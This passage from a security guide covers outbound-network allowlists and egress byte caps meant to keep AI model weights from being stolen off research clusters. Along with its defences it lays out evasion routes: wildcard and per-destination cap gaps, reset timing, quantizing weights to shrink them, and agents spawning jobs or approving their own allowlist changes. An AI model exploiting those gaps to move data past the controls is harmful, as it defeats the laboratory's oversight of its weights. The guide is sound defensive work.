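3. Can it be limited to our own account? This matters when the job has to log in or send something. A tenant restriction can do it, or a host name that belongs to a single customer.
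4. Can the name be narrower? The reviewer replaces a wildcard with the exact names in the proxy's log, and adds a path if the proxy can check one.
5. Can fewer jobs have it? An image build can often make the connection instead of the training job.
6. When does it end? The reviewer sets a date even if the researcher expects to need the host indefinitely.

The form can answer the first question by searching the mirrors as soon as somebody enters a host, which keeps many requests from reaching a reviewer. If a job can read unreleased weights and the answers to the second and third questions are both no, the reviewer should refuse the request and suggest moving the part of the work that needs the host to machines without weights.

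### Who approves, and how quickly

A request for a documentation site needs less scrutiny than a request for file storage. Three tiers of review are enough for most clusters, and the tier depends mainly on whether the job can read unreleased weights.

| Tier | Requests | Approvers | Target answer | Longest term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | An exact, download-only host, for jobs that can't read unreleased weights | A colleague on the researcher's team and the platform engineer on duty | Two working hours | Six months |
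| Medium | An upload-capable host that the proxy limits to downloads or to the laboratory's account, for the same jobs | The platform engineer on duty and a security engineer | Same working day | Three months |
| High | Any outside host for jobs that can read unreleased weights, any wildcard, and any upload-capable host that the proxy can't limit | The head of security and the person responsible for the weights | Two working days | 30 days |

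These review times are starting points, and a small team may have to lengthen them. It should lengthen the high-tier time first, because high-tier requests should be rare and researchers can plan around them. Slow low-tier reviews delay people who only want a small file.

The approvers should each have different knowledge. The colleague can judge whether the job needs the host, and the engineer can judge what the entry would permit. In the high tier, the person responsible for the weights can refuse more easily because none of their deadlines depend on the request.

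### A request for all of Amazon's storage

A researcher wants a public speech dataset of 800 gigabytes, which a university keeps in S3, Amazon's cloud storage. The proxy refuses her download, and she fills in the form:

```yaml
- job: any job in the research namespace
  host: "*.s3.amazonaws.com"
  direction: download
  volume: unknown
  duration: ongoing
  owner: speech-team
  reason: speech data
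```

Allowing the wildcard `*.s3.amazonaws.com` is an easy mistake to make because published lists contain it. GitLab includes it in a list of recommended domains that customers can turn on for its agents. The list is off by default, and GitLab warns that the domains on it could be used to take data out. On a research cluster, the entry would let every job in the namespace send files to strangers' S3 buckets.

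The entry might not have fixed the download. Amazon also gives each bucket a host name that includes its region, such as `example-speech-corpus.s3.us-west-2.amazonaws.com`, and the wildcard doesn't match that form. After the next refusal she would probably have asked for `*.amazonaws.com`.

The reviewer goes through the questions with her:

- The internal store doesn't have the dataset, but she needs the files rather than a connection. An import job on machines without weights can download them once and put them in the store.
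- The bucket allows anonymous reading. The proxy for import jobs can therefore permit only GET and HEAD requests and remove any credentials.
- The bucket belongs to the university, so the laboratory can't limit the entry to its own account. The reviewer instead checks that the university's website links to this bucket, because anyone can register a plausible name.
- One host name is enough if she sets the bucket's region in the download tool.
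- Only the import job needs the entry.
- At one gigabit a second, the download takes just under two hours. Three days leaves time for a failed attempt and for checking the files' hashes.

The approvers grant this entry on 1 December:

```yaml
- job: dataset-import          # runs on machines without weights
  host: example-speech-corpus.s3.us-west-2.amazonaws.com
  methods: [GET, HEAD]
  remove_credentials: true
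  volume_in: 800 GB
  volume_out: 20 MB            # 20,000 files, about 1 KB per request
  owner: the researcher
  backup_owner: speech-team
  reason: one copy of the corpus for the internal dataset store
  expires: 2026-12-04
```

The allowlist for training jobs doesn't change. If the import proxy reads only host names, it can't enforce the `methods` and `remove_credentials` lines. That would be acceptable on the import machines because they hold nothing worth stealing, but not for a job with access to model weights.

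Her first request was in the high tier, which gets an answer in two working days, but the narrower one is in the medium tier, so she can have the data the same day. Researchers who know this have a practical reason to request narrower access.

### Keeping the list as reviewed code

Each granted entry is a record in a text file that engineers keep in a repository. A program generates the proxy's lists and any matching firewall and resolver rules from this file. To change the list, somebody proposes an edit, which takes effect only after the approvers accept it. The repository then holds the reason for every entry, so people can look it up years later.

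GitLab's *Security considerations for flow execution* advises customers to protect the project file that contains an agent's network rules by blocking direct changes to the main branch, naming the file's owners, and requiring their approval for edits. The file can also contain a setup script, which runs outside the sandbox with the credentials of whoever starts the agent. A reviewer who reads only the domain list could therefore approve a script that the network rules don't restrict. On a research cluster, the allowlist should have its own file with no commands in it.

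The two-approver rule follows a principle in *SP 800-53*, the catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency NIST. The catalogue advises designers to consider requiring several people's consent before a highly critical operation, so that no single mistake, deception or breach of trust can cause irreversible damage. A laboratory can't undo the theft of its model weights, and with two approvers, an attacker can't open a route by stealing one employee's account.

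To close gaps in the rule, the repository's settings must not count the requester as an approver and should cancel any approval when the change is edited afterward. Both approvers must also be people. GitLab's agents act under an identity tied to the user who started them, so an operator with a similar arrangement should test whether an agent can approve a change on that user's behalf.

#### Checks that run before a reviewer looks

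A program can reject many bad entries within seconds of somebody proposing them. Useful checks include the following:

- A field is missing, or the expiry date is later than the tier allows.
- The host contains a wildcard. GitLab's sandbox refuses a bare `*` but accepts `*.domain.com`, which is too permissive for a cluster that holds weights.
- The host is on a list of known upload-capable services, and the entry has no limit on methods, paths or accounts.
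- A mirror already serves the host's files.
- The name doesn't exist in DNS, which usually means a typing error.
- The named owner has left the laboratory.

A high-tier request can override the wildcard and upload checks, but the override should be a separate line in the file that states the reason. The list of upload-capable services will always be incomplete, and a new file-sharing site will pass every check, so the reviewer still has to consider whether strangers can receive data there. The checks need the same protection as the allowlist, or somebody could weaken a check and add the entry it would have rejected in one edit.

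An administrator can still change the proxy directly during an outage, so a scheduled program should compare the live rules with the repository every hour, restore the approved version and report any difference. The payment card industry's security standard requires configuration files to stay consistent with the active configuration, including for infrastructure managed as code, according to WithPCI's unofficial copy, *1.2.8 Configuration files for NSCs are secured from unauthorized access*.

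### Emergency entries

The normal process is too slow for a training run that stops at 2 a.m. on a Saturday. If the run uses 1,000 graphics processors that cost $2 an hour each, every hour of waiting wastes $2,000. The engineer on call needs a way to add an entry immediately.

An emergency entry should apply only to the stopped job and expire after 72 hours. An entry added at 2 a.m. on Saturday would last until 2 a.m. on Tuesday, so the owner would have all of Monday to make an ordinary request. The system should open that request automatically and send it to the usual approvers. If they refuse it, they delete the emergency entry the same day.

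One person's approval is reasonable for a job that can't read model weights. If the job can read them, a second person on call should also approve, because an attacker can create or invent an emergency. Waking a colleague might leave processors idle for half an hour, which would cost $1,000 in this example.

The system should refuse a second emergency entry for the same host within a month. Otherwise, a team can renew the entry every three days and never face a review.

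### One central list, or a baseline that projects extend

A central team sees every request, so it notices when three groups want the same model hub and could share a mirror. But its reviewers know little about each job and can become a bottleneck. Reviewers on the project team know what its jobs do and can answer in minutes, but they share the requester's deadline, which gives them a reason to approve too easily.

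GitLab's sandbox offers both arrangements. Strict mode keeps the list central, and flexible mode lets projects extend the administrator's baseline.

| Setting in the project's file | Flexible mode | Strict mode |
|---|---|---|
| Extra allowed domains | GitLab adds them to the baseline | GitLab ignores them |
| Extra blocked domains | GitLab adds them to the baseline | GitLab adds them to the baseline |
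| GitLab's recommended domains | The project's choice replaces the administrator's | The project can only switch them off |
| Access to all Unix sockets (connections to other programs on the same machine) | The project's choice replaces the administrator's | The project can only switch it off |

The third row has the largest effect. In flexible mode, a project can switch on the recommended domains with a single line in its file, even if the administrator left them off. This adds about 170 entries, including GitHub, Google's cloud storage and ten wildcards, without changing the administrator's baseline.

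GitLab's *Project-level Network Access Control for Remote Flows* explains why the company delegates network access control to projects. Project maintainers wanted to connect agents to outside services while still meeting security requirements, and GitLab wanted safe defaults for new projects. It released the project settings first and planned the central ones for a later version. This order is sensible for a company whose customers build many unrelated products.

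A research cluster should start from strict mode because all its projects share the same weights and the same outside connection. GitLab describes a similar approach to approving agents' use of tools, in which a project's rules must be at least as strict as its group's.

Limited delegation can still work for low-tier requests. Teams could approve exact, download-only hosts for their own jobs if the hosts pass the automatic checks, while the central team decides everything else. The central team should receive a weekly list of the hosts that teams added. A host that several teams have approved separately is a good candidate for the next mirror.

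### How entries leave the list

Expiry dates remove most entries without anyone having to decide on each one. The program that generates the proxy's list leaves out every entry whose date has passed. It must run daily, because if it runs only when somebody edits the file, an expired entry can stay active until the next edit. It should also close any open tunnel that an expired entry had allowed.

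Two weeks before an entry expires, its owner receives a message listing the reason for the entry, when it was last used, how much data was sent and received, and any mirror that has appeared since the approval. If the owner does nothing, the entry lapses. To renew it, the owner submits a short new request, and the approvers ask the six questions again. The message has no renewal button, though one would be quicker, because many people would press it without reading.

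The operator should also remove any entry that no job has used for 90 days. A few legitimate uses are less frequent, such as an annual licence renewal. Their entries can lapse between uses, because the repository keeps the old records and the owner can copy a few lines to propose an entry again.

Traffic in the proxy's log doesn't always mean that an entry is needed. Automatic version checks, like those of Hugging Face's library, can create regular traffic to a host that nobody needs. Regular use of one subdomain can make a whole wildcard entry seem necessary, although the log also shows which exact names could replace it. The log doesn't show whether traffic is approved or a thief's, so a sudden increase on an old entry should prompt an investigation.

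Removing an entry sometimes breaks a job that nobody remembered. Operators can limit the damage by blocking the host for one working day before deleting its entry. They should do this on a Tuesday morning, when people are there to notice, and the error message should explain how to restore access. If a job that can read unreleased weights uses the entry, operators should skip the trial and delete it.

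A fixed maximum, such as 60 entries, gives people another reason to remove old entries, because once the list is full they have to delete one to add another. They may also be tempted to merge several names into a wildcard, so each wildcard should count as ten entries. GitLab's limit of 500 domains per list is too high to encourage people to remove old entries.

### What NIST and the card industry require

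Two widely used standards include parts of this process, though neither is specific to AI research. One is NIST's *SP 800-53*, written mainly for US federal systems. Its control SC-7 covers a system's boundary with outside networks, and numbered enhancements add detail.

Enhancement 5 requires organisations to "Deny network communications traffic by default and allow network communications traffic by exception", and NIST confirms in its discussion that this includes outgoing traffic. Enhancement 4 is closer to an expiry rule. Organisations must document each exception, including the need behind it and how long that need will last. They must also review the exceptions and "remove exceptions that are no longer supported by an explicit mission or business need".

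NIST wrote enhancement 4 of SC-7 for external telecommunications services. Enhancement 5, the default-deny rule, requires neither a review nor an end date, so a cluster could comply even if every entry on its list were permanent. Even under enhancement 4, each organisation chooses how often to review. An operator who cites SC-7 as evidence of a good process should say which enhancements apply and how often reviews take place.

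Whether these rules apply to a system depends on its baseline, the set of controls required for systems of its sensitivity. CSF Tools' *SC-7(5): Deny By Default / Allow By Exception* places enhancement 5 in the moderate and high baselines of the previous edition. The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5* lists both enhancements under FedRAMP Moderate, the middle level of the US programme that approves cloud services for government use. A laboratory that sells such a service may have to meet them for that service, but the requirement wouldn't normally cover its research cluster.

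NIST has also begun to adapt the catalogue to AI. In a draft outline, NIST (2026) assumes that organisations have already implemented the moderate baseline, which would make default deny a starting point. Its examples of further controls include enhancement 10 of SC-7, which requires organisations to prevent data theft and test whether data can get out. The outline covers companies that use predictive models, for example to screen job applicants. In January 2026 NIST planned a separate volume for AI developers.

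PCI DSS, the card industry's standard for businesses that handle payment card data, is more specific about timing. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 SAQ D for Service Providers r2* (2025) requires a review of network security controls at least once every six months. According to GuidePoint Security's *PCI 101*, these controls include firewalls and other technology that enforces network rules, so a similar review of a research cluster would cover the proxy's list and the Kubernetes policies as well as the firewall.

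Assessors also check that, after a review, the business removed or updated any rule without a current justification, according to WithPCI's *1.2.7 Configurations of NSCs are reviewed at least once every six months*. It advises businesses that change their rules often to consider more frequent reviews. The standard's change-control requirement covers removals as well as additions. A laboratory that follows the same requirement can have approvers accept an entry's expiry date when they approve the entry, so that it can lapse without a second approval.

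If a reviewer skips the six-monthly review, every old entry stays, whereas an entry with an expiry date disappears if its owner ignores the expiry message. Expiry should therefore remove most old entries, leaving reviewers to check things no single owner sees, such as the number of upload-capable hosts on the whole list. At five minutes an entry, reading the 48 entries in the earlier expiry example takes four hours. Reading 400 would take 33 hours, and few people would do that carefully twice a year.

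The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft that builds on NIST's catalogue, goes further. It prohibits external connections for the network where a laboratory develops and runs its most sensitive models. That network has no allowlist to review, but reviewers would still have work, because data from outside must undergo automated screening and human review in an isolated staging area. The speech dataset would need those checks even though its host would have no allowlist entry.

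### The case against slow review

The interview studies suggest that researchers work around burdensome rules. If so, making them wait several days for a review could leave a cluster less safe than a longer allowlist would. This objection is strongest for low-tier requests, where the new entry adds little risk and the delay pushes people towards a riskier workaround.

Fast answers and good mirrors address much of this problem. If 20 requests arrive in a month and 12 are for packages, models or public datasets that a mirror could serve, only eight need a decision. The reviewers then have more time for each one, and the list grows more slowly. Even a two-hour answer is slower than a ten-minute copy through a laptop, so the refusal message has to point to the mirror straight away.

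A reviewer with a two-hour target may approve a doubtful entry to avoid the argument a refusal would start. A laboratory can reduce this pressure by counting "use this mirror instead" as a response that meets the target. It should also let reviewers move doubtful requests up a tier, which resets the deadline.

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of whether faster answers reduce workarounds on research clusters.

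### Signs that the process is failing

A review process can keep running long after it stops having any effect. The operator can usually see this in the repository and the proxy's log.

| Sign | Measure | Cause for concern |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers approve whatever arrives | Share of requests refused or narrowed | None in three months |
| Answers are slow | Median time to answer, and the slowest tenth, for each tier | The slowest tenth take more than twice the target |
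| The emergency route has become the normal one | Emergency entries as a share of all additions | More than one in ten |
| Owners renew without thinking | Share of expiring entries that owners renew | More than three-quarters |
| Nobody is responsible for old entries | Entries whose owner has left | Any older than two weeks |
| Somebody bypasses the repository | Live rules with no record in the file | Any |
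| Researchers have stopped asking | Refused connections that lead to no request | A rising number while mirror use stays flat |

The thresholds are rough, and a laboratory should adjust them after collecting a few months of data. The last row needs the most care because a falling number of requests can mean either that the mirrors work or that people have stopped making requests and found a way around the allowlist. Rising mirror traffic suggests that the mirrors work, while large files that appear in shared storage without an import record suggest that people are getting around the allowlist.

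PCI DSS has a separate check to catch rule reviews that were recorded but never done. According to the copy Securitm publishes, somebody must confirm at least every three months that the reviews took place on schedule, without repeating them. On a research cluster, a person outside the platform team could do this in an hour by comparing the review dates with the repository's history.

The operator can also test the reviewers. Once a quarter, the security team submits a plausible request in the name of a researcher who has agreed to take part. The request is for a host that accepts uploads and that the automatic checks don't cover. If the approvers grant it, the team withdraws the entry before any job can use it and works out what the approvers should have asked.

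## Measuring and capping what leaves

If approvers allow a host that accepts uploads, a limit on how much data leaves the cluster can still stop a theft of weights, even if they misjudged the host. The limit works because weights are large and most research traffic is incoming. The import job for the speech dataset, for example, sent about 20 megabytes of requests to bring in 800 gigabytes, a ratio of one to 40,000. By comparison, a job that sends even a few gigabytes is easy to notice.

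### What Anthropic has published about its bandwidth controls

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes limits on the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold its model weights. If unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft, security systems can block the traffic. Many of Anthropic's other controls follow common practice at security-conscious companies, but it called these "preliminary" and "experimental". It expected to lower the limits over time until a thief would find it very hard to finish copying a model before someone noticed, even after compromising many of its other systems. The limits were evidently not that low in May 2025, and Anthropic gave no figures.

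To set the limits, Anthropic's staff had to find out how data was leaving the company's systems, and the company reported that this had also already improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. Other operators can expect some surprises from the same exercise, such as finding a crash reporter that uploads the contents of a job's memory.

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic listed the bandwidth controls first among its notable protections for weights and claimed only that they make the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights more time-consuming and detectable". The limits were still among the ten controls in the next report, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of it. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six, so outsiders can't tell whether the bandwidth limits have exceptions.

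Anthropic doesn't claim that its current protections would stop sophisticated insiders or nation-states that target it specifically. This matters for a bandwidth limit because those attackers are the most likely to copy a model slowly over several months.

In 2025 Anthropic also called the limits a step towards networks with no outside connection, which it thought might eventually be necessary. By May 2026 it was "skeptical" that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. In October it reported that it had built prototypes, mainly to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity. It planned to move some inference (running finished models) into isolated environments "in the near future", but gave no date for moving research work.

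### How long a terabyte takes

The time it takes to steal a model's weights is their size divided by the rate at which they can leave the cluster. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so copying it out takes about 22 hours over a connection of 100 megabits a second and 13 minutes over one of 10 gigabits a second. With a cap of 10 gigabytes a day, it takes 100 days.

It may seem natural to set that cap separately for each destination, since the allowlist already has a line for each. The time then becomes:

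days = size of the weights ÷ (number of destinations × daily cap for each)

If each destination has a daily cap of 10 gigabytes, a list of 50 destinations allows 500 gigabytes to leave every day, or a terabyte in two days. If operators seldom remove entries and the list grows to 400, a terabyte can leave in six hours. Each approval raises the cluster's total allowance by 10 gigabytes a day, although nobody has decided to raise it.

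That calculation assumes every destination can receive the data. If only one in ten can, a list of 50 gives the thief five usable destinations and the copy takes 20 days, still a fifth of the time the operator planned for. A wildcard makes this worse if the proxy counts by host name, because every new name under `*.cloudfront.net` gets its own 10-gigabyte cap.

Per-job caps have the same fault. If 500 jobs may each send 200 megabytes a day, 100 gigabytes can leave daily, and the terabyte can be stolen in ten days. Only a cap on the whole cluster sets a minimum time for a theft. Smaller caps are still useful because they show who is sending the data.

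### Counting every route out

Figures from the proxy's log cover only traffic that goes through the proxy. Data also leaves over private links to storage, through the mirrors' own connections, and onto employees' laptops. A researcher who copies a file from the cluster to her laptop over the company network has moved data out of the cluster, even though it never crossed the internet gateway.

A second count, taken at the cloud firewall or from the network's flow logs, catches traffic that bypasses the proxy. The two counts won't match exactly, because a computer downloading a file keeps sending short acknowledgements to the server, which can add up to nearly 2% of the download. For the 800-gigabyte dataset, that could be 14 gigabytes, more than a day's cap. The budget should therefore count the data that jobs send through the proxy rather than every packet that leaves. If the firewall's total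 is much higher than the proxy's count plus the acknowledgements, something is using a route the operator doesn't know about.

For the same reason, a simple speed limit on the gateway's outgoing connection works badly. With a limit of one megabit a second, acknowledgements alone could hold downloads to about 55 megabits a second. Some Kubernetes network plugins can limit how fast a pod sends, but that limit also applies to traffic inside the cluster, so it would slow down a training job saving its work to internal storage.

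#### Counting in time to stop something

A proxy that records bytes only when a tunnel closes can't enforce a cap, because if a tunnel stays open for a week, the proxy records nothing until the week is over. Redivis, a platform for sharing research data, also can wait several hours for Google Cloud to report how many bytes a download sent, so until then it counts each download at its full requested size.

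The proxy can't know in advance how much data an outgoing tunnel will send, but it can reserve part of the cluster's data limit for the tunnel in small blocks, say 10 megabytes at a time, and stop the tunnel when the limit is used up. With 50 tunnels open, at most 500 megabytes is then reserved but unsent. All copies of the proxy have to share the same limit. If two copies each enforce a separate 10-gigabyte limit, the cluster can send 20 gigabytes.

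When an institution on Redivis sets a monthly limit of 50 gigabytes per user, the limit applies to the user's total across all the organisations that inherit its settings, so joining a second one doesn't add another 50. Administrators are exempt, however. On a research cluster, that exemption would remove the limit from the accounts most attractive to a thief.

The budget also shouldn't reset at midnight, because a thief could send 10 gigabytes just before the reset and another 10 just after, which takes under half an hour at 100 megabits a second. Network engineers avoid this with a token bucket, which refills the allowance continuously, at about 116 kilobytes a second for 10 gigabytes a day, and caps how much unused allowance can accumulate. With a one-gigabyte cap, ordinary bursts go through at full speed, but nobody can save up a week's allowance.

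### Budgets for a job, a person and the cluster

The operator can set the first budgets from a month of logs, leaving out bulk transfers. Suppose the cluster normally sends three gigabytes a day through the proxy, mostly text for outside models that grade evaluations, and six on its busiest day. These budgets would fit it:

| Budget for | Example limit | At the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A job that can read unreleased weights | Nothing outside the cluster | The proxy refuses, and any attempt raises an alert |
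| An evaluation job | 200 megabytes a day | The job loses its outside connections |
| An import job | The volume in its approved request, plus half | The job loses its outside connections |
| All of one person's jobs | 1 gigabyte a day | All of that person's jobs lose their outside connections |
| The whole cluster | 10 gigabytes a day, and 150 in any 30 days | The proxy stops all outgoing data, and the on-call engineer gets a phone call |

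The individual limits add up to far more than the cluster's limit. If the cluster has 200 researchers, they total 200 gigabytes a day, enough to move a terabyte in five days. That is acceptable because researchers rarely all need their full allowance at once, and because the cluster's limit still applies. The individual limit keeps one faulty script from using more than a tenth of the cluster's daily limit.

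Jobs that software agents start should count against the person who started the agent. Otherwise an agent that creates 50 jobs gets 50 allowances.

The 30-day limit slows a thief who copies data gradually. With only the daily cap, a thief could copy a terabyte in about 143 days by using the seven gigabytes that the cluster normally leaves unused each day, without displacing any legitimate traffic. Normal use comes to 90 gigabytes over 30 days, so a limit of 150 leaves the thief 60, and the copy takes nearly 17 months. A thief who takes more than that will soon reach the limit, and researchers will complain about refused connections.

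### Transfers that are meant to be large

Some legitimate transfers are larger than a theft would be. Training jobs regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the model with the extra data needed to resume training. If a run saves three terabytes every four hours and the laboratory copies each checkpoint to a second site, 18 terabytes leave the cluster every day, 1,800 times the cap in the example. Raising the cap to allow these copies would make it useless against theft.

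Checkpoint copying should therefore have its own route, which researchers and their jobs can't control. Jobs save checkpoints only to storage at their own site. A separate service, or the storage provider's replication feature, then copies them over a private link to one fixed laboratory account. Anthropic describes a related control, cloud policies that prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter.

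The replication route needs its own check. Comparing totals is too crude, because if the operator tolerates a 5% difference on 18 terabytes, 900 gigabytes could leave unnoticed, nearly the whole model from the earlier example. It is better to match the name, size and hash of each file on the destination account against the checkpoints the training runs saved, and to investigate any extra file.

Other large transfers happen only occasionally, such as sending a finished model to the machines that serve customers or sharing a dataset with a university. The US All of Us programme, which collects health data from volunteers, has a procedure for this kind of exception. Approved researchers analyse the data on its platform, and egress limits apply even to the summary statistics they may take out. The All of Us Research Program's *Large Download Requests* explains that researchers with a large summary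 file can ask for a temporary exemption by describing the data and confirming that it contains no individual participants' records. An approved exemption covers one user in one workspace for 48 hours, and anyone who needs longer has to ask again.

A laboratory's version should state the destination and the number of bytes as well as the time. A 48-hour window with no size limit allows more than two terabytes to be sent at 100 megabits a second.

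The files that leave must also be the ones that were approved. *A five-safes approach to a secure and scalable genomics data repository* describes how a platform called RAPTOR checks this. When a researcher asks to take files out of a secure workspace, the platform copies them to storage that the researcher can't open or change, and whoever contributed the original data can inspect the copies. In an interview study, *Next-Generation Capabilities in Trusted Research Environments*, 13 of 19 trusted research environments kept a copy of everything they let out. For model weights, keeping only the hashes is safer, because every additional copy must also be guarded.

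### What an alert should trigger

The All of Us Research Program's *Egress Alert Policy* describes what happens when a researcher exceeds the program's egress limits. The platform shuts down the virtual machine that caused the alert, and the researcher gets an email with a form to fill in. The security team typically asks whether the researcher was active at that time, what they were doing, and whether they downloaded anything. If they did, the team also asks how much, how fast, by what method and through which ports. When the volume is high, the platform's developers automatically disable the account until the security team has reviewed the answers.

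The policy refers to an "egress size threshold" but doesn't give the figure. Keeping the figure private may be reasonable, because a thief who knew it could stay just below it, but honest researchers then have to guess. A laboratory couldn't reuse the figure anyway, because a harmful extract of health records can be much smaller than a model.

Ordinary work sets off some of these alerts. A query with a very large result, a notebook full of printed tables or a command that produces an unusually long error message can trigger one, even if the researcher downloads nothing. The programme advises researchers to split up large workflows, clear old output and print less. It doesn't publish how many alerts turn out to be real violations, so the policy is evidence that a research platform can run such a system, but not that the system catches data theft. Verily's *Perimeter policy*, for another research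 platform, describes a similar response when a user sends too much data within a set period. The machine may shut down, and the user may lose access temporarily or permanently.

On a research cluster, the proxy can respond to an alarm by cutting the job's outside connections and letting it continue. This is often better than shutting the machine down, which would stop an expensive training run and erase memory that investigators may need. The cut will barely affect a job that uses internal mirrors and storage, so a false alarm does little harm and the response can be automatic. The system should also cancel any outside credentials the job holds.

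The security team should then speak to the job's owner in person or by phone, because an email may reach someone who has stolen the owner's account. The owner may not know the answer, particularly if a model wrote the program, so the alert needs to include the job's name, its destinations, the bytes it sent in the past hour and month, and the usual figures for that kind of job. In the interview study, the most advanced environments already included the user's name and address, the time, the file name and the file size in their export alerts.

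Automatic cutoffs matter because people take time to decide. In the two and a half hours it took OpenAI to stop its September training run by hand, a thief could send 112 gigabytes over a connection of 100 megabits a second, or 11 terabytes over one of 10 gigabits. With the refilling budget described above, the thief could send about two gigabytes.

### What fits under the cap

The 100-day figure applies only to a very large model. The table shows how long other data would take to leave under the example budget, including its gigabyte of saved-up allowance.

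| What leaves | Size | At 100 megabits a second | Through the cluster's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trillion weights, one byte each | 1 terabyte | 22 hours | 100 days |
| The same weights, half a byte each | 500 gigabytes | 11 hours | 50 days |
| The 8-billion-parameter model from the fine-tuning job | 16 gigabytes | 21 minutes | 36 hours |
| The same model, half a byte per parameter | 4 gigabytes | 5 minutes | 7 hours |
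| A fine-tuning adapter | 200 megabytes | 16 seconds | 16 seconds |

Storing each weight with less precision lowers the model's quality somewhat, but a thief may accept that to halve the transfer time. An adapter is a small file of changes that turns an existing model into a fine-tuned one. If the existing model is public, the adapter contains everything the laboratory added.

Passwords, access tokens, research code and the description of a new training method are smaller still, so no cap that lets researchers work will keep them in. Short lifetimes help with credentials. Anthropic makes privileged cloud identities log in again every hour, which limits how long a stolen session is useful, and in August 2026 it reported that it had reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems containing weights. A training method can't expire, so a laboratory has to protect it by limiting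 who can read it and which destinations jobs can reach.

The cap also does not stop a thief who reads the weights directly from cloud storage, so the storage needs its own byte counts and should refuse requests from outside the laboratory's networks. According to rud.is, Anthropic's August list includes network rules that reject privileged operations from unapproved locations.

A cap gives staff more time to respond to a leak, but it helps only if someone does respond. An operator can therefore base the cap on the longest period in which nobody might. If the office closes for ten days at New Year and the on-call engineer misses the alert, a cluster capped at 10 gigabytes a day could lose 100 gigabytes before anyone returned. That is a tenth of the one-terabyte model, but enough for six copies of the 16-gigabyte one. A laboratory whose most valuable models are small needs a lower cap, or can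 close the cluster's outside connections over the holiday.
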